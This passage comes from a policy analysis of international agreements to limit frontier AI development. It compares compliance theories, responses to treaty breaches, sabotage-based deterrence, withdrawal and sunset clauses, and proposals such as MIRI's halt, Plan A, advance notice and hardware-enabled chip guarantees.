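By contrast, *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that most breaches are not deliberate. Treaty language is vague, governments lack money or expertise, and changes in an economy take time. A government may also fail to control its own companies. American and West German firms supplied Iraq's nuclear weapons programme even though both governments restricted such exports. Sanctions don't help much with these problems. Chayes and Chayes would rather clarify the rules, offer technical help and make the accused state explain itself. As others rebut its excuses one by one, it has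 to choose between complying and openly defying the treaty. They also think a treaty can tolerate some violations, much as the police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit.

Krasnoyarsk is one of their examples of successful persuasion. Persuasion did work there, but Gorbachev also wanted a strategic arms treaty that he couldn't have while the radar stood. Their account fits the Soviet biological weapons programme badly. Neither vague treaty language nor a lack of capacity explains that breach, and according to CISSM only four Soviet leaders are certain to have known all about the programme, so there was little point in persuading the diplomats. A Chinese or American official who denied that a secret AI project existed might also be sincere.

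Both approaches have a place in an AI agreement, because a company that misjudges the size of a training run needs a different response from a government that hides one. The regulation of oil tankers, which both sides of the debate cite in their favour, suggests how to combine them. From 1954 to 1978 an international agency limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but the limits had little success because nobody could watch the captains. The agency then required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily see the tanks, while Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner some $20,000 a day. An AI agreement could similarly require monitoring equipment in every large data centre, and bar any operator without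 it from buying chips or selling its services abroad.

### Responses short of ending the agreement

An agreement can survive cheating. Egel and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union violated SALT II by developing a new missile and encrypting test data that it should have shared, yet the superpowers still negotiated the INF Treaty and started work on START. Egel and Vaynman recommend that negotiators write graduated responses to violations into the agreement. Since 1972, American and Soviet or Russian treaties have set up joint commissions to deal with irregularities. The Iran nuclear deal let the other parties reimpose ("snap back") sanctions if they were not satisfied with Iran's answer to an accusation, and lift them again if Iran returned to compliance. The law of treaties also lets a party suspend part of a treaty after a serious breach by the other side.

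The mildest response to a breach of an AI agreement is closer inspection, but the talks with Russia in the 1990s show how a guilty state can keep inspectors out by arguing about procedure. Before signing, the two governments would therefore have to agree on the definitions, the equipment, the list of sites and what each could ask to see in return.

The next response is to cut off trade or chips. The size of the penalty doesn't have to match the violation or the harm to the victim. Downs and colleagues argue that it only has to cost the violator at least as much as it gains by cheating. In Gan's example the gain is 0.7. If the other side relied on sanctions alone and never restarted its own programme, they would have to cost the violator

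0.7 / (chance of a timely finding),

which is 0.7 if detection is certain, 1.4 if the chance is one half, and 2.2 if it is 32%. The last figure is as much as the violator would lose if its rival restarted. Sanctions that severe would be expensive for both sides, but they would keep the pause in place, and the victim could lift them afterwards.

Cutting off chips also works slowly, because a state in the middle of a breakout already has most of the chips it needs. In Gan's model, freezing a follower's stock of chips on the first day of a breakout would delay it by only about three months, and a later ban would delay it less. China could also keep making its own chips. If the breakout produced a decisive lead, the violator might no longer care about sanctions.

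A government can also resume its own development, provided it would prefer a race to waiting. In the tariff model, the victim punishes for a fixed time and then returns to the treaty. Returning is harder with AI, because nobody can unlearn what researchers discover during the race. The victim might limit the damage by announcing in advance that it would stop again once it had matched the violator's best model and inspectors had shut down the secret project.

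Any delay before the leader restarts shortens Gan's response window. Suppose inspectors need a month to check a finding, the governments consult for another month, and the leader then needs a month to restart. With that three-month delay, even at the highest rate of findings that both sides would pay for, monitoring would stop deterring a breakout around month 7 of the pause, instead of month 18.9. If the leader prepared its restart during the inspection and talks, the delay would be two months and deterrence would last until about month 11. A rule that forbids any preparation until the talks have failed would therefore make cheating safer.

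### Sabotage in place of a treaty

The harshest response to a breach is force. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states rely on the threat of force instead of a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to derail the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres. This expectation is meant to deter every state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such threats would be a smaller burden on states than a race and less likely to fail.

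The plan needs no treaty or agreed limit, but it needs information at least as good as a treaty would need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that fires missiles at a building because it wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system there, perhaps after the rival has started to hide its work. With the error rates used earlier for false alarms, a government that attacked after one alarm would attack an innocent rival about two times out of three. Even if it waited for two independent alarms, it would do so about one time in five. It could stop a restart it had made by mistake, but it couldn't undo a missile strike. Without a treaty, it would also have no inspectors to send before attacking.

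Cyberattacks are less likely than missiles to start a war, but they may not be enough to stop an AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. A well-funded AI project could also use its own models to find and fix weaknesses in its defences. If sabotage stopped working, only the threat of bombing would remain, and that threat would weaken over time because better algorithms and better ways to spread training across many sites would eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

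They still think the idea deserves study as a way to buy time if a catastrophe or a decisive lead seemed close, but they can't say whether it would carry more risk of nuclear war than an open race. The threat of force would probably be safer as a last resort under a treaty, after inspectors had investigated and the accused government had been able to respond. But inspections would also help an attacker choose targets, which gives both states another reason to keep inspectors out.

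### Leaving lawfully

START was to last 15 years, after which the parties could extend it by five years at a time. Either side could leave earlier, on six months' notice, if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause, arguing that the treaty hindered its defence against missiles from terrorists and rogue states. These examples come from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which surveys how eight earlier treaties dealt with exit.

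Governments know little about what AI will be able to do in three years, so they may hesitate to sign a treaty they can't easily leave. Finke adds that a government with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. Omitting an exit clause also doesn't guarantee that every government keeps participating. In 2023 Russia accused the United States of violations and suspended its participation in New START without withdrawing from the treaty.

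An easy exit can also help a state that plans to break out. It can stay within the limits while it stockpiles chips, keeps its researchers together and designs its next training run, then give notice and start at full speed on the day the notice period ends. This is tolerable if the other side can do the same, which requires a notice period longer than the time that side needs to restart, and inspectors who stay until the last day. It would be worse if a state began a forbidden run in secret and gave notice when it expected to be caught. The treaty could bar a party from leaving while inspectors are investigating it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons similarly bars a party at war from leaving until the war is over.

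Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, which is shorter than the notice period in nearly three quarters of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. Four months would also be enough for a leader that needs a month or two to restart. It would not protect members against a secret project that began long before the notice.

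### Deciding when the limits should end

A treaty also needs a way to end, or to loosen its limits, once AI development is safe enough. Finke found that none of the eight treaties specifies a condition that would show it had achieved its purpose. The analysis assumes that China and the members of NATO have capped the computation used to train a model, and that they will raise the cap in steps. It then grades seven possible triggers against four criteria, which it ranks in this order:

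- **Accuracy**: does the trigger reflect the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it cheaply?
- **Sovereignty**: does it leave each government a plausible way out?
- **Verifiability**: can everyone tell when the condition has been met?
- **Precedent**: have earlier treaties used it successfully?

| Trigger for loosening or ending the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
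|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

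Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. A fixed date does not depend on the risk at all, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. The medium grade for a period without incidents seems generous, because Finke doubts that safe use of today's models is good evidence that stronger ones will be safe, and points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident.

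A joint project scores low on sovereignty because it might become more powerful than its members, and any country whose participation was required could delay the end of the limits by staying out.

Preparedness is hard to verify. Governments could ask a council of experts whether AI had become safe enough, but they might not accept its answer. They could also require a model to withstand a set number of hours of attack by testers. In one such trial, 3,000 hours of testing produced no method that defeated a model's safeguards on all ten test cases. After the developer opened the test to the public, several people managed it within five days.

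The precedent for setting conditions later is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left binding cuts to a separate agreement, which they reached in 1987. Finke would reverse the order for AI, imposing the limits at once and setting the conditions for lifting them later.

The recommended agreement lasts five years. In that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for loosening the limits. The conditions have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members can't agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up, partly because of the relative success of the 1922 naval treaty. That treaty is a weak precedent because it allowed any member to leave on two years' notice after a minimum term, and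 Japan did so.

In Gan's baseline, monitoring would also deter a breakout for much less than five years, so the agreement would need cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips. Because an extension requires consent, a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limits to expire. Negotiators could reverse the default so that the cap stayed in place until everyone agreed to raise it. But then the country that was ahead could block any increase indefinitely, and Beijing would have good reason to reject that rule.

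## Proposed AI agreements put to these tests

Finke's five-year cap is one of several AI agreements that researchers have proposed. Four others range from a worldwide halt that could last for decades to a requirement to announce large training runs. The stricter agreements are meant to provide more safety, but governments would have to give up more and rely more on monitoring.

### What each agreement would require

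The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with those two as the first members of its governing council. The main rules are:

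- No training run may use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.
- Members ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.
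- Members deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. They answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and may go on to disrupt the violator's project.

The limit is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as it allows. People could keep using existing models, but the halt on stronger ones would last until the danger had passed. One suggested condition for lifting the halt is a record of several years' success at making AI do what its makers intend.

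Plan A would let AI keep improving for longer. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for the plan, *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, just before companies would have automated AI research. AI then advances under shared limits until 2035, when it matches the top human experts, and both countries pause development until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

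Under Plan A, companies train models only in audited data centres and publish their training methods, but not their models' parameters. Each country regulates its own companies. The stock of chips keeps growing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, explains that new American data centres would go to Mongolia and new Chinese ones to Canada. If the deal broke down, each owner would destroy its sites before the nearby rival could seize them. Both sides would then fall back on an agreed reserve of chips that reflected the balance before the deal. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

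Daley describes a much lighter agreement. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation and let monitors follow it, but the agreement would not limit how much computation a run could use. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access if something looked wrong. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley gives no figure for the threshold because the example is meant for analysing verification, not as a draft treaty.

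The fourth agreement relies on secure processors attached to AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how this hardware could support many different limits. An international body would choose a trusted design, oversee the factories, and keep a register of chip plants, AI chips and data centres. Governments could then make a verification agreement, in which the processor reports what the chip has done, or a ruleset agreement, in which it also blocks whatever the rules forbid.

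### The same questions for all four

| | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Daley's notice | Secure chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would a cheat gain? | A lead over rivals that have all stopped | A lead during the pause, built partly on published methods | Surprise and a head start of some months | Depends on the rules, and more if they block the victim's chips |
| What would others see, and how soon? | Large clusters early, research late or never | Declared sites continuously, hidden ones perhaps never | A large undeclared run, ideally while it is under way | Tampering, if devices or factory checks reveal it |
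| How long could they take to respond? | Years against a small hidden cluster, months after an open breach | Over a decade against hidden chips, by the team's estimate, but much less against a large site | What remains of the training run | They could restart at once if chips only report, later if chips block |
| What would inspection expose? | Chip locations, workloads and researchers' activities | Almost all research methods, and possibly users' conversations | Chip records and the timing of training runs | Chip designs and factories, but less of the work itself |
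| Why would the leader sign? | It fears superintelligence more than it values its lead | The same fear, with less progress to give up | It doesn't expect a short lead to last | It wants proof of compliance without opening its laboratories |
| Why would the follower sign? | It escapes a race that it may lose | It gets the leader's methods and a likely tie | It hears of the leader's advances sooner | It doesn't have to rely on the leader's word |
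| What follows a breach? | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of the new data centres | Closer inspection or loss of market access | Penalties that the treaty would have to specify |

### Why MIRI's halt has to restrict research

The compute limits would not stay effective for long by themselves. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 chips need five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it is possible. A single discovery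 could also remove much of the limits' protection at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of about seven.

The ban on research is therefore essential, and it is the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues think that at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. A state could evade this check by using its discoveries only in training runs hidden from inspectors.

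A small hidden cluster would take a long time to become dangerous. With 1,000 chips, worth about $31 million, a cheat could pass the legal limit in a month but would need almost eight years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Because the agreement leaves existing data centres in place, a government that openly broke it and expelled the inspectors from a site with 20,000 chips could finish the same run in under five months. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain might lengthen this to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI. They rely instead on the other members to intervene in time. The Soviet and Russian breaches took much longer than five months to resolve, between 30 months and 11 years.

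Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. They say neither government was worried enough to agree in mid-2025, but that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. By the simple threshold for racing alone, a government that considers catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good would be undecided at 10%. So the halt requires leaders who think the risk is higher than 10%, or who consider extinction more than nine times as bad as victory is good.

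Supporters of Plan A doubt that a long halt would survive. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a member of the team puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. If that rate stayed constant, about one such agreement in four would last 20 years, and one in eight would last 30. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt might fail too soon, but reply that nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve, and that governments can shorten a long halt if they later find it unnecessary. A member of the AI Futures Project also wrote, in the discussion under the group's *AI 2040*, that a full shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

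### Why Plan A depends on destroying data centres

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute gives a similar answer. If all the world's chips could do the work in 18 months, 1.5% of them would take about 12 years.

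That rough calculation leaves out copying, which Plan A would make easy. *Five counterintuitive insights* compares three levels of openness, using estimates that are largely its author's own:

| What companies reveal | Share of AI progress a secret project could use | Share of safety information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| All training code and methods | 38% | 90% |
| Reports from auditors who work in isolation | 24% | 40% |
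| An occasional yes or no from those auditors | 7% | 0% |

The author prefers full openness because outside researchers could then check the companies' safety work. Most further progress would have to come from more chips, which a secret project can't copy.

The team's members had different intuitions about how dangerous secret projects would be and remain uncertain, according to *Additional research for Plan A*. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance at around 20% that one overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the others to react. A comment on AI Futures Project's blog quotes the team's estimate that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of victory in the scenario. The commenter argues that China would gain by signing and cheating even if its project failed, because the deal would slow America down. The deal would also slow China's declared companies, but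 a government that expected to lose an open race might still find that exchange worthwhile.

The five-year pause is also far longer than the 18.9 months that Gan finds supportable in his baseline. By 2035 the leader might have no lead, since published methods would have let companies around the world catch up. Gan finds that an agreement between equals holds only if a decisive breakout would require a lead of at least the critical window, which is 6.9 months in his example. Cheap monitoring would help, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Plan A's authors, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that monitoring might add only 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

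Plan A adds chips deliberately. More compute lets companies make progress without relying on algorithms that leak, and lets them use safer but less efficient methods. But *Plan A by AI 2040* warns that if the deal broke down, the extra chips would make the race much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down. The data centres in Mongolia and Canada are meant to address this risk. If both sides destroyed them, the chips added since 2029 would no longer shorten the time to respond.

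Carrying out the threat might be too harmful to the country that made it. In Gan's example, the victim of a breakout gains 0.4 by racing instead of waiting. If losing its own data centres reduced its payoff by more than 0.4, it would do better to tolerate the violation. Plan A predicts enormous economic growth with the new chips, so this loss would increase every year, and the threat would become less believable as the chips became more dangerous.

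A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, asks how governments would settle disputes before one side triggered the destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how models might keep learning on the job. American regulators want to forbid it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The essay objects that the plan gives them no procedure for deciding, although each could cripple the other's economy. One side might also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, for instance because it thought its own economy depended less on chips. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but warnings about AI would come from experts who disagree with one another.

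A co-author of Plan A replied that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that open research backed by the threat of destruction would already be better than the present situation. This is a fair argument that the plan would be good for the world, but it doesn't explain why Washington or Beijing would accept the threat without knowing how disputes would end.

The essay also objects that the monitoring equipment would give governments access to nearly everything people ask AI, because only a small share of chips would come with a full guarantee that nobody keeps the conversations. The author answered that the plan could work with a much larger share, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives.

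Some critics think Plan A is too open. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement expects public research to produce an algorithm that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware. This critic would put Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories and make it a crime to spread what researchers discover there. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm, and they are best placed to use it in secret. MIRI's ban would face the same problem if its inspectors found such an algorithm.

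Alexander expects China to sign because it is losing, so an enforced tie would suit it. The critical essay doubts that Beijing thinks it is losing, given its lead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. Plan A's author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but thought the United States would then have more. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, also sees an obstacle in Washington, because the plan assumes that a president could quickly compel the AI companies and bind the country for a decade. The plan's authors put the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

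### When advance notice is worth having

Daley's agreement would reduce surprise but not the number of powerful models. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 chips takes almost five months. A government that knew about the run from the start could use that time to begin its own, strengthen its computer defences or demand an explanation, but it would have none of that time if it found out only after the developer had trained and copied the model. The monitors therefore need the records while the chips are running, and a way to investigate within weeks.

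Daley argues that both sides would want notice only if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A follower might want it anyway, but a leader that thought a few months' head start could be decisive would lose its advantage by giving notice. So the agreement is easiest to reach, but also least important, when a breakout seems least decisive.

The threshold would miss some advances, since developers can add capabilities by letting a model reason for longer, without a new training run to declare. MIRI's argument against waiting also applies to advance notice, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how companies train the next one, which requires more intrusive inspection. Washington or Beijing would learn that such a model was coming, but the notice would give neither a right to stop it.

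### What secure chips would have to prove

Aarne and Petrie write that neither side would trust hardware the other designed. People have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, and a physical device would be harder to check than a published standard. The two sides could design the hardware together and make each other justify every choice. Or each could build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make the enclosures hard to open. They couldn't safely do the same with the processor inside, because its maker might hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the rival's chips.

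Factories would need permanent supervision, with representatives of each bloc on site and outside organisations testing the processors. Customers would receive devices at random, so that a cheat couldn't buy up a batch it had compromised. If 1% of devices were compromised, a buyer that needed 10,000 of them for a large secret training run would have to buy about a million. Random allocation gives less protection against model theft, since one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

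A violator gets a shorter head start if chips only report forbidden training than if they block it, because blocking also delays the victim's response. In their stability analysis, Aarne and Petrie find that both kinds of agreement could hold under reasonable assumptions, though they simplify each government's choice to a yes or no. But chips that only report can't prevent a violation, which is why Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse wanted chips that block forbidden training.

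Older chips without the devices would remain a danger. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured in 2026, chips made before the agreement would be 15% of the total after two years and 6% after three. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also think owners could defeat remote checks on chips in unknown locations, for example by refusing to update the software. Aarne and Petrie's register of chips and data centres is meant to solve this, but the agreement would still need the inventories, inspectors and intelligence agencies that the other agreements rely on.

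### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues also propose reaching a halt in stages, because governments aren't ready for one. The two sides would begin with transparency and other confidence-building measures, then add restrictions as political support grew. They note that arms control has usually developed this way.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Early measures might include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research. He expects slower American progress to slow China too, because Chinese companies build on American work. He compares the later cooperation to that between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when their officials were in constant contact although neither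 government trusted the other.

The United States could safely start slowing AI development alone, but only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, while Gan's model allows twelve months. A rule that slowed American companies without stopping them would leave more time, but Beijing would still have to respond before the American lead ran out.

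An agreement to give notice could be an early stage, because it needs many of the same chip inventories and training records as a cap. Daley suggests that national or unofficial groups test the monitoring tools in parallel before governments settle their positions. An international group of scientists did something similar for the ban on nuclear tests, but that work took two decades. Aarne and Petrie would likewise begin with an interim standard for secure chips, based on existing technology, and develop a better one later.

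Delay would also weaken the limits. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, three years of preparation would let a run of 10²⁴ operations achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. To be as strict as intended, MIRI's treaty would then have to open with a limit of about 3.7 × 10²². That is barely above the present draft's threshold for requiring approval, so almost every run that the draft now allows under supervision would become illegal.

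### Depth against feasibility

Governments can accept a notice agreement more easily than a halt because it leaves them free to race, but this also means it does little to reduce the danger of racing. Whether the easier agreement is the better goal depends on how much safety it gives up. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A and 20% with no slowdown. If governments have a 5% to 20% chance of adopting the plan, pursuing it raises the expected chance of a great future by about 4 to 15 percentage points. To match that, a notice agreement with a 50% chance of adoption would have to raise the chance of a great future by 8 to 30 points if adopted. These are guesses by people who favour Plan A, and the well-executed version is less likely than the plan in general, so the increase needed from a notice agreement may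 be smaller.

A modest agreement also gives governments less reason to pay for monitoring. Suppose notice is worth 0.3 to each side, a fifth of the gain from cooperation in Gan's example. At his price, even spending all of that on monitoring would buy only 0.011 findings a month, or a 5% chance of detecting an undeclared five-month run. If a government that was caught lost only the agreement, it would cheat whenever hiding a run was worth more than about 0.02. An agreement to give notice would therefore need much cheaper monitoring, perhaps from records that companies already keep, or a penalty larger than the loss of the agreement, such as the suspension of market access that Daley suggests.
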